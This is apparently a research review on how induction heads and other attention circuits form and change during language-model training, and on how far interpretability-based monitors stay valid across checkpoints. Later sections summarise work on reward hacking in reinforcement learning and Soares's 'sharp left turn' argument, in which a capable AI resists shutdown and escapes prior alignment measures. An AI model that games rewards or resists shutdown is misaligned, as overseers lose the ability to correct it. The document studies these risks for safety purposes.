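Surprisingly, the change happened in the first layer. Singh and colleagues took the second layer from the end of training and put it into the network at earlier checkpoints. From the initial jump onwards, this made little difference to the network's behaviour. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the network behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint. So the second-layer heads did much the same thing throughout, attending to a label and copying it. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. A label then no longer carried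 information about the character next to it, so the second layer had to match the label itself with the character in question.

A modified version of the three-number example from the theory of the jump illustrates why the early strategy appears at all. Let *b* and *c* stand for the second-layer parts that both strategies need, *a* for the first layer's use of the previous token, and *d* for the first-layer part of the memory strategy. Reduced to single numbers, Singh and colleagues' model is

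L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)².

The loss is μ when the context strategy is perfect (abc = 1) and *d* is zero, and it is zero when the memory strategy is perfect (dbc = 1) and *a* is zero. The last term penalizes *a* and *d* both being nonzero, since the first layer can't fully support both strategies. In the full model, *d* is a longer list of numbers than *a*, so it takes longer to learn. The context strategy therefore appears first, and then *d* grows and drives *a* back to zero.

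The two strategies also help each other, because they share *b* and *c*. When Singh and colleagues trained the network on data that required the context strategy, it made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it a second layer from a network that had ended up using memory.

In the model, setting μ to zero makes the context strategy last. Singh and colleagues reasoned that this strategy was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When they put an identical drawing in the context, in-context learning no longer faded. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network.

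Language is probably closer to this last case. A token that recurs in a text is identical each time, and what follows it is often specific to that document, so memory is a poor substitute for copying from earlier in the text. This may be why induction heads remain strong in language models after trillions of tokens. Still, the toy results show that a model can lose an ability while keeping the heads that produced it.

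### What a monitoring tool should depend on

A finding about what a model does can stay true after a finding about which head does it has become false. After 20 billion tokens of training, OLMoE could find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, and head L7H15 did this. After 5 trillion tokens, the model still copied in this way, but L7H15 no longer did.

A monitor built at the earlier checkpoint to measure induction from OLMoE's two strongest induction heads would have shown almost no induction by the end of training, even though four other heads were above the threshold. A monitor for the labelling network could be wrong in the opposite way. If it checked only whether the second-layer heads still attended to a label and copied it, it would have shown no change while the network switched from using the context to using its memory.

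A monitor for a model in training should therefore search again at each checkpoint for the heads that perform the function. For induction, this is practical because a program can score every head with the same test. The cut-off needn't change much between checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, the noise level Xu estimated from random targets stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 times the baseline at all five checkpoints tested. Repeating the search would have found the heads that took on the function later, but not the duplicate-token heads, which perform a different part of the task. To find those, the developer would also have to disable heads and measure the effect on behaviour.

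A behavioural test such as the swapped labels is a further check that doesn't require knowing which components to examine. It would have exposed the change in the labelling network at once. But the developer has to think of the right test, and the training task would have shown no sign of a problem.

Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so a monitor can safely read particular heads. But Tigges and colleagues point out that developers often continue to train or fine-tune models already in use. After each update, the developer would need to check that the heads the monitor reads still do the same job.

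## Do induction heads still explain in-context learning in trained models?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying could not do this alone, so their hypothesis includes a looser kind of induction. If the context contains A\* followed by B\*, and the current token A resembles A\*, the head makes the model more likely to predict a B that resembles B\*. They compare this to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts a similar outcome.

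Later experiments confirm that induction heads copy and that this copying accounts for much of the jump in the in-context learning score. But when a large model learns a task from a few examples, other heads usually matter more.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-weight model

The evidence for looser induction came from heads in the largest model Olsson and colleagues studied. All of these heads copy repeated random tokens, so they count as induction heads, but two also do something more abstract.

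| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head attends to the word whose meaning should come next, even where English, French and German order their words differently.

To study the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines that pair a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination, such as 0 for a month with an animal and 2 for a colour with an animal. When the model has to predict the number, this head puts about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly over the earlier numbers. After "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although "grey bird" also contains "bird".

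These examples show that one head can do both literal and abstract matching, but they don't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way. Olsson and colleagues call the examples anecdotal and say they make the broad hypothesis plausible.

The pattern-matching task is also easier than many few-shot tasks, because the right number is already in the context. Suppose a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. Copying from the most similar example would give Athens or Beijing. The right answer, Cairo, has to come from the model's weights, and the examples only show what kind of answer to give. So some part of the model must identify the task from the examples and pass that information on.

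### Heads that carry the task

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that a model's internal activity contains a compact representation of the task in a few-shot prompt. This representation is called a function vector, and the heads that supply it are function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt looked for these heads in 12 models, using a method from one of the groups:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, such as translating English into French, and average the head's output.
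2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hello" might go with "merci" and the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average from the correct prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer.

The head's function vector score is

score = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement),

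averaged over many prompts and tasks. A high score means that the head's output alone helps the model do the task, even when the examples are useless.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads by this score. They added up these heads' average outputs for a task and inserted the sum about a third of the way through the layers. Most models, though not Pythia 2.8B, then recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on shuffled prompts.

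These function vector heads did not overlap with the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function vector scores. Removing the best induction heads in an experiment may therefore also remove some heads that encode the task.

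### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads in each model by induction score or function vector score and removed the top 1 to 20 per cent. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found.

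They then repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they kept any that were also top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads still reduced it a lot. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored high on both measures. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million weights.

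Induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score in the larger models, though their lead shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results seem to contradict those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because of the choice of measure.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. Running the final test on separate tasks doesn't remove this advantage. The experiment also left intact the heads that serve both functions, so it can't show whether induction is useful within them. It does show that large models can do these tasks reasonably well without the heads that specialize in induction.

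### Few-shot tasks that reward copying

How much copying helps depends on the task. The HAPAX model, which Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying, nearly matched an ordinary model's few-shot accuracy on average, but there were large differences between kinds of task. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts whose examples omit the right answer.

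| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer left out | HAPAX, answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating words | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Letters and spelling | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Classifying passages | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The ordinary model had a large advantage only at classifying passages, and lost it when the examples left out the right answer. On one of these tasks, judging sentiment, its accuracy fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent. This suggests that copying produced much of its original score. It doesn't show that the model had almost no ability to judge sentiment, because if a task has two labels and every example carries the wrong one, a model that copies labels will do worse than one that guesses.

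Copying matters even more when the answer appears in the question. The ordinary model correctly picked the first of three listed words 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 19.1 per cent for HAPAX. Induction would therefore look essential to few-shot learning on a benchmark of such tasks, but unimportant on a benchmark of translations.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that removed the reward for copying similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it, as well as identical ones. Its average accuracy on the tasks in the table was 10.9 per cent, about half the ordinary model's. This could mean that inexact copying contributes to few-shot learning, as the 2022 hypothesis implies. But the stricter rule excluded 52.5 per cent of the training tokens, and the researchers warn that it may also have removed useful training unrelated to copying. The stricter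 model was still better at translation than the ordinary one.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues identified concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. These heads work partly independently of token-level heads, which copy one token at a time.

To tell heads that copy only the next token from heads that carry whole words, they used words like "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave a model a sequence ending with the word, then began to repeat the sequence. At the token just before the word's second appearance, they took one head's output and inserted it into a run in which the earlier copy was missing. A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. If it also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it is probably carrying information about the whole word.

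The heads also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token-level heads attend to "window" and concept-level heads attend to "ane". By the last token of a word, earlier layers have usually combined its pieces into a representation of its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each group of heads from four models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. Without token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without concept-level heads, it could still copy nonsense but could no longer translate words or give synonyms. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either group of heads was enough for that task. Results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

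When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-level heads and asked a model to repeat a text, the model often paraphrased it. For example, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. A test of exact copying would have counted this as a failure, though the model had kept the meaning.

Concept-level heads still differ from function vector heads, because they mostly supply the content, while function vector heads supply the task. Feucht and colleagues took the output of concept-level heads from a prompt that translates the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and inserted it into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese for "child". When they transferred the output of function vector heads between translation prompts, the model translated the same word as before, but into a different language.

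The separation isn't complete, since the top concept-level head in each of the two Llama models is also its top function vector head. These results support part of the 2022 hypothesis, because induction does extend to meanings. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described may have been a concept-level head, since it attended to the right word but did little to raise the probability of that exact token. The results also show that mostly different heads do the abstract and the literal copying, so a search for heads that repeat random tokens would miss many of the heads that copy meanings.

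### Do function vector heads develop from induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no function vector heads that turned into induction heads.

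They suggest that learning induction first may make the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, a head may keep doing induction but take on other jobs, which would lower its induction score. They consider this less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so the first explanation can't cover every head.

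HAPAX is close to a direct test of whether function vector heads need strong induction heads as precursors. Şahin and colleagues found that function vector heads still developed in a model that copies poorly, and that they remained important for few-shot tasks. Function vector heads therefore don't require strong induction, though it might still speed up their development.

One limitation is that the HAPAX run ended at step 19,900, when function vector heads had only begun to strengthen in the Pythia models, which used the same settings. Training also didn't fully suppress induction. Some HAPAX heads still attended where an induction head would, but six of the ten that did so most strongly made the repeated token less likely, so a head can keep this attention pattern and use it for something other than copying.

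Few-shot learning may rely more on the first half of the induction circuit than on the second. When Şahin and colleagues removed just the top two previous-token heads from the ordinary model, its few-shot accuracy fell to nearly zero. This makes sense if the model has to connect each example's answer with its question before it can infer the task. The same removal hurt HAPAX less, so it had probably learned to spread this work over more parts.

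### Learning to infer a task in stages

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied how task inference develops in a two-layer attention-only transformer followed by a small classifier. Each sequence showed four items with their labels, then a fifth item to label. Each sequence used one of three tasks, which gave the same items different labels. The fifth item never appeared among the four examples, so the network had to infer the task from them and recall the fifth item's label from its weights.

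Accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention patterns changed at each one.

| Stage | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Attends to the item in question | Attends to the item in question |
| 2 | About 75% | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the item in question |
| 3 | 100% | Joins each example item to its label | Attends to the example labels |

In the first stage, the network did not use the examples, and its answers were in effect guesses about which of the three tasks applied. In the second, it used the labels without matching them to their items.

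Minegishi and colleagues explain why this helps with a simpler case that has two tasks, *K* items and a different label for every item. Suppose the fifth item has label 5 in one task and label 9 in the other. If 9 appears among the examples, it already belongs to another item, so the answer must be 5. With four examples, the wrong label appears with probability 4/(*K* − 1). The network gets these cases right and half of the rest, so its expected accuracy is

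½ + 2/(*K* − 1).

For nine items, this is 75 per cent. The trained networks' accuracy closely matched the theory. This partial strategy may also explain why large language models often do well when the labels in their examples are random.

The final circuit begins like an induction circuit, by joining neighbouring tokens. But it has no earlier copy of the fifth item to match, so the second layer gathers information from all the labels instead. Minegishi and colleagues could reproduce the ordinary induction circuit by using one task and always including the fifth item among the examples, so the task determined which circuit the network learned.

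Accuracy rose more smoothly in networks with several heads per layer, because different heads could learn different strategies at the same time, but the attention measurements still changed abruptly. A smooth improvement in few-shot accuracy therefore doesn't show that the underlying circuits develop smoothly.

### Two mechanisms in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced both kinds of mechanism in the same type of network. They trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each with its own probabilities for moving among ten symbols. The network could either count what had followed each symbol so far, as a statistical induction head does, or recognize which chain had produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities from its weights. Recognizing the chain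 needs less context but works only for chains the network has memorized.

The recognition circuit turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averages the vectors over the whole sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

The first layer's attention and MLP compute λ, and the second layer's attention takes the average. A second MLP then combines φ with the current symbol to make the prediction. The MLPs are essential because if each pair's vector were just a sum of one part for each symbol, the average would show how common the symbols are but not which tends to follow which.

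Gibson and colleagues tested this account by taking φ from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from a different chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain. In this respect, φ works like a function vector in a language model.

The number of chains determined which mechanism the network learned. With fewer than about 94, it learned to recognize the chains and never formed an induction head. With more, it formed an induction head first, then later switched to recognition if there were fewer than about 7,000 chains and kept the induction head otherwise. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the switch takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches it.

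The lower boundary depended on which of the two circuits developed first. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of attention to the previous symbol, and rose about tenfold when they sped up recognition by giving the network the chain's identity. The mechanism a network ends up with can therefore depend on which circuit develops faster, as well as on which one predicts better.

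The recognition circuit can also handle new chains. It did so in a simplified network that could not form an induction head, when φ could hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training data contained enough chains. So good performance on unfamiliar sequences does not prove that a model is using induction.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and Gibson and colleagues note that researchers have not yet found a full circuit for task representations in a large language model. But the study gives a concrete reason to expect more than one mechanism. It also fits the timing in Pythia, since the induction head forms abruptly while the final improvement in recognition is gradual, much like the slow strengthening of function vector heads.

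### Different models or better experiments?

The description of the mechanism has held up. *Reading Without a Reader* reports top induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, and removing token-level heads from much larger models stops them from copying nonsense. The mechanism's role in the jump has also held up, since the HAPAX model copied poorly and its score did not jump.

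The claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models is now much narrower. It holds for few-shot learning mainly where the answer is in the prompt, and it remains unproven for the in-context learning score. Induction heads affect that score more than function vector heads do, but their lead shrinks as models get larger, and the comparison doesn't show what share of the total they produce. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists copying as one of several current explanations of in-context learning, alongside inferring a hidden task and a kind of learning within the model's ordinary computation.

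This revision came from new tests, not new kinds of model. Four of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models were versions of GPT-2, which came out three years before the 2022 hypothesis, and none of the 12 was larger than the 13-billion-weight model Olsson and colleagues had examined. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy directly, removed heads from models with billions of weights, and separated two kinds of head that earlier ablations had mixed together. The broad claim was an extrapolation from small models, and it failed when researchers tested it.

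However, the models change during training. At step 2,000, a Pythia model has induction heads but hardly any function vector heads. Someone studying it then could have described its copying correctly and still missed the heads that would later matter most for few-shot learning.

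## Are other sudden changes in training as easy to interpret?

Researchers have studied several other sudden changes in the training of language models, but they understand the mechanism behind each one less well than they understand induction. The best-known comparison is grokking, but most of that work uses small networks on closed problems such as modular arithmetic, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that its quantitative findings hold in large-scale training. Sudden changes in grammar, factual recall and technical vocabulary are closer comparisons.

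### Grammar in BERT

BERT is a masked language model, so it learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. During training, some of its heads specialize in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed this kind of attention through three training runs. They picked the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its attention pointed to the right word. (This is a different group from Chen, Luo and Pan, who traced induction heads to training texts.)

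The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score rose sharply as this drop began and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and grammatical ability, as measured by BLiMP, jumped shortly afterwards. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the incorrect one. The jumps also appeared on measures without a threshold, so the scoring method didn't cause them.

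To test whether the attention mattered, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was trained to minimize:

usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
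| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty on throughout, neither jump clearly occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that complex grammar depends on this attention. The dependence is only partial. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the penalized model still scored 17 points above that, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discouraged all heads from attending to related words for any purpose, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with grammar.

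Rewarding the attention raised the loss a lot and did not improve BLiMP scores. The attention score also didn't predict grammatical ability across ordinary runs with different seeds. The score is a good early indicator that a model is about to develop grammar, but a poor measure of how much grammar it has.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. When the researchers penalized grammatical attention, another strategy appeared at about 6,000 steps. A model that got a head start on this strategy did slightly better, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the researchers kept the penalty on for too long, the jump in grammatical attention never came, even after they removed it. The models did worst when the penalty was removed while the other strategy was developing.

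The change is abrupt, and researchers know one important part of the mechanism, but they haven't traced how later layers turn this attention into a preference for the correct sentence. No one described BERT's circuits before the jump and then checked whether the description still held afterwards. Once formed, the attention mostly lasted, though it was steadier in some runs than in others.

Something similar happens in models that predict the next token. Aoyama and Wilcox found that heads specializing in grammatical relations form in Pythia during the same phase change as induction heads.

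### Borrowing attention from a later checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of what a model already has before a jump, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence, completing a pattern, and the sentence about John and Mary. For each model and prompt, they found the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's top prediction.

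They then compared that checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded where one of its heads attended. They then ran the earlier model on the same prompt and forced that head to attend to the same places, leaving everything else as it was, including the information the head copied from those places. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 whose imposed patterns most raised the probability of the right answer. Imposing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the repetition task, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, as expected of an induction circuit.

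The earlier model could therefore already use the right information if its heads attended to the right places. An account of its MLPs, or of what its heads copy, might well have stayed accurate through the jump, but an account of where its heads attend would not have.

One reason to be careful with this result is that Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they then used to show the combined effect. Sixteen heads is also a third of the 48 in the small, 70-million-weight Pythia. And the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the probability could have risen fairly gradually between them.

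The timing varied much more than it did for induction heads, where it typically shifted by 16 per cent or less between seeds. The same ability appeared at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average and more reliably. The timing may have been less regular because each test covered only a single prompt, which is narrower than a general ability to copy. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially.

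Baherwani and colleagues argue that jumps like these happen because the right attention pattern is hard to find. They trained small transformers on artificial grids in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the model had made no progress after 10,000 steps. When they nudged its attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps. This agrees with the experiments in which supplying parts of the induction circuit removed the plateau. But the right cells in these grids are always in the same relative position, whereas an induction head has to find its target from the content of the text.

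### Recalling facts

For factual recall, the evidence about individual heads is more detailed, but it reveals little about whether recall appears suddenly. *Time Course MechInterp* tested OLMo-7B on prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of" at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, and again at the end of training. Accuracy first reached 80 per cent at about 104 billion tokens for places and about 293 billion for people's names. The right name was often among the model's top ten guesses well before it came first, so part of the later gain came from ranking these candidates better. The checkpoints are about 21 billion tokens apart, roughly eight times the length of the induction phase change in large models, so a jump could easily fall between two of them. Barez and colleagues describe a separate study in which the attention circuits for recall formed while performance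 was flat, before it improved rapidly.

The researchers also assigned heads looser roles than "previous-token head" or "induction head", based on where a head is useful rather than what it computes. They traced which heads contributed to each token of a sentence, and counted a head as general if it contributed, on average, to more than a tenth of all the tokens. They counted it as answer-specific if it passed that level only for the answer to a particular fact.

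The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95 per cent chance of staying general. An answer-specific head had a 48 per cent chance of keeping its role and a 29 per cent chance of becoming inactive. Some of this turnover may come from the cut-off, because a head whose contribution is close to one tenth can change role after a very small change in that contribution. The researchers report that the overall trends held at other reasonable cut-offs.

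They also point out that the answer-specific heads in the finished model had an overlap of just 0.2 with those at the checkpoint before it. This doesn't necessarily mean the heads changed rapidly at the very end of training, because more than two-thirds of the training run lies between the earlier checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the finished model, at 2,731 billion.

A finding that a certain head takes part in most predictions would therefore probably have lasted, but one that a certain head helps supply "Ottawa" could have been out of date at the next checkpoint. The MLPs looked steadier than the heads, partly because each MLP contains many neurons. The researchers acknowledge that a unit that large is likely to look general even if its parts are specialized.

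### The same kind of head in different models

Results can also fail to carry over from a small model to a large one. Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* studies how models learn multi-token terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text". A binding score measures how strongly attention heads join these tokens into one unit. Early in training, models with higher binding scores also did better on questions about the terms (a correlation of 0.57), but later the correlation became slightly negative (−0.20). In Pythia 1B, the score levelled off by step 15,000, while accuracy kept improving until step 143,000. Eight checkpoints per Pythia model are too few to show whether either change was abrupt.

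Removing the binding heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Tran concludes that the larger model no longer needs these heads and that they now interfere with its performance. If so, someone who had worked out what the heads do in the small model would have been badly wrong to assume they do the same in the large one.

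The evidence for this striking reversal is weak. The two figures are exactly a sixth and a third, as they would be if two of 12 answers changed in one model and four of 12 in the other. The same two figures appear in the code for an earlier version of the study, Tran (2026), *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, and that code includes a pilot set of 12 prompts about three terms, so the test may have been very small.

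Model size may not be the cause either. Tran also tested five copies of GPT-2 Small that differed only in their random seed. Binding and performance went together in four of them. In the fifth, the heads seemed to suppress the right answer. If the seed alone can reverse the effect, comparing one small model with one larger model can't show that size caused the difference. Removing the heads made almost no difference in OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already recognized nearly all the terms.

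Two heads can have the same attention pattern but affect the output in opposite ways, as happened in the HAPAX model, so researchers need to test a head's effect again in each new model.

A head's effect can also fade within one training run, as it did for some early induction heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed heads in two Pythia models. These heads attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning, as "wooden" does for "bat". In the 14-million-weight model, removing two such heads together at step 2,000 did far more harm than removing either alone. The paper reports that by the end of training, removing heads of this kind had no more effect than removing the comparison heads.

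### Reinforcement learning

All of these changes happen while a model learns to predict text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards the model when its final answer to a problem is correct. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes existing findings on how this training works as mixed and inconclusive.

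*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines a model whose scores improve even though the rewards it is trained on are random or wrong. It argues that the model had already memorized answers from contaminated training data, and that the new training gave it a shortcut to them. The weights changed most from layer 21 onwards, and the paper finds that these layers reorganize the model's internal state instead of storing new knowledge. If this is right, a model's test scores can rise a lot while its knowledge stays largely the same. The finding may not apply to training with correct rewards, which might teach the model something new.

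Barez and colleagues describe a study that tried to predict when reinforcement learning will go wrong. It sorted the changes between successive checkpoints into four types, including reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality that users see falls. A statistical model predicted future reward hacking from signs such as how varied the outputs were and how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point. It scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These signs can warn a developer that something is wrong, but they don't identify a circuit.

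The largest model these studies examined for changes during ordinary training is OLMo-7B, and its checkpoints were too far apart to date a jump. None of this work both dates a jump precisely and identifies the circuit behind it in a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

### Did researchers find induction heads because they are simple?

Three features make induction easier to explain. Researchers can test for it cleanly with repeated random tokens, and the circuit can consist of as few as two heads. Induction also produces a visible bump in the loss curve, because copying can help predict nearly a third of the tokens in ordinary text.

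Most abilities have none of these advantages. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that cuts the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand. The average loss falls by 0.002 nats, which nobody would notice. If the model learns hundreds of such skills at different times, the loss curve looks smooth.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this is what usually happens. They point out that earlier researchers chose a skill first and then looked for a sudden change in it, so they could find only the jumps they had thought to look for. Their own method begins with the training data. It splits the change in loss on each example among different directions in the space of weights. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution of one stretch of training is approximately

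(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b).

If the slope is −0.5 and the weights move by 0.2 along this direction, that movement lowers the loss on that example by 0.1. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, then group examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

The researchers tested the new method on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit of the answer the model was predicting. The new method also picked out the examples that required carrying a digit. In a model trained on English, the method again found groups that the researchers could interpret.

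This is good evidence that models learn different skills at different times, but weaker evidence that they learn each one suddenly, because the method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The method also identifies which examples improved together, but researchers still have to find the heads and MLPs responsible.

Researchers can also introduce selection after they have found a jump. When Baherwani and colleagues ranked heads by how much their attention patterns helped, many of the top heads were attention sinks, especially at early checkpoints. They discarded every head whose attention to the first token had increased throughout the prompt, to focus on heads with interpretable behaviour. That is reasonable for finding a previous-token head, but it means the interpretable patterns in their results are partly a product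 of the filter, and some of the heads with the largest effects remain unexplained.

Some jumps may not come from a small set of parts that researchers could identify. Barez and colleagues note that many heads can each develop gradually while their combined effect produces a sharp change in performance. Researchers also usually derive internal measures of progress from mechanisms they already understand, so the evidence on how well these measures track a jump doesn't cover unexplained abilities.

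The selection objection is thus strong against the idea that sudden changes are generally easy to interpret. It is weaker against the evidence on what lasts, since researchers chose induction because they could measure it, without knowing whether its heads would keep doing the same thing. Even so, a skill's measurability and its persistence could be linked. Training reinforces a skill that helps with nearly a third of all tokens more consistently than it would a rarer one.

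A fairer test would choose the jumps before anyone knew whether they could be explained. Researchers could use a method like that of Kangaslahti and colleagues to list the changes in a training run, pick some at random, try to trace the circuit behind each, and publish the failures along with the successes.

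## Must a sharp jump in capability make earlier understanding obsolete?

The induction jump gives a language model one new skill. Some AI safety researchers expect a far larger jump, after which an AI system could act effectively in many domains it wasn't specifically trained for. They expect the methods that had kept it safe to stop working at that point. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, called this a "sharp left turn" in 2022. If he is right, an interpretation made before the jump might be of little use for understanding the model afterwards.

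### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that a system's abilities generalize further than its alignment, its tendency to do what its developers intend. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and a sex drive helped them do so. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their overriding goal. They invented contraception and went on enjoying food and sex.

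Soares attributes the difference to an "attractor well". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they push a system towards general competence. No equally strong force pulls its goals towards what its developers prefer. A competent system also has a reason to resist shutdown, so Soares expects training that made a weaker system accept shutdown to stop working. He doesn't assume that the system rewrites itself to become smarter, since humans outperform chimpanzees without doing so.

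Soares explains his concern about interpretability in a follow-up essay. He imagines scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution. They decode most of the visual cortex, and their understanding stays current through the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools developed to study vision reveal little about how it reasons about topology. He argues that people could just as quickly lose the ability to interpret an AI's concepts with tools that worked before the jump.

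Soares still supports interpretability research. He thinks it would solve the central problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design made it easy to direct at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people enough understanding to direct it there. He is sceptical about all three conditions.

Other researchers reject the comparison with evolution. The essay *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews the dispute, including Quintin Pope's argument that humans transmit ideas at a much higher bandwidth than other animals. Language models already resemble humans in this respect, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap. The essay replies that progress also requires selecting good ideas and building on them indefinitely. An AI that could do all of this might go far beyond existing human knowledge.

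### Does the threat require a sudden jump?

Researchers who tried to make Soares's claim more precise divided it into three parts:

1. A system's abilities will generalize to many new domains.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during this transition.
3. People won't be able to intervene, because they notice too late or can't make progress in time.

They treated suddenness as optional. Abilities might generalize in a discrete transition, which would increase the risk, but they might also do so continuously.

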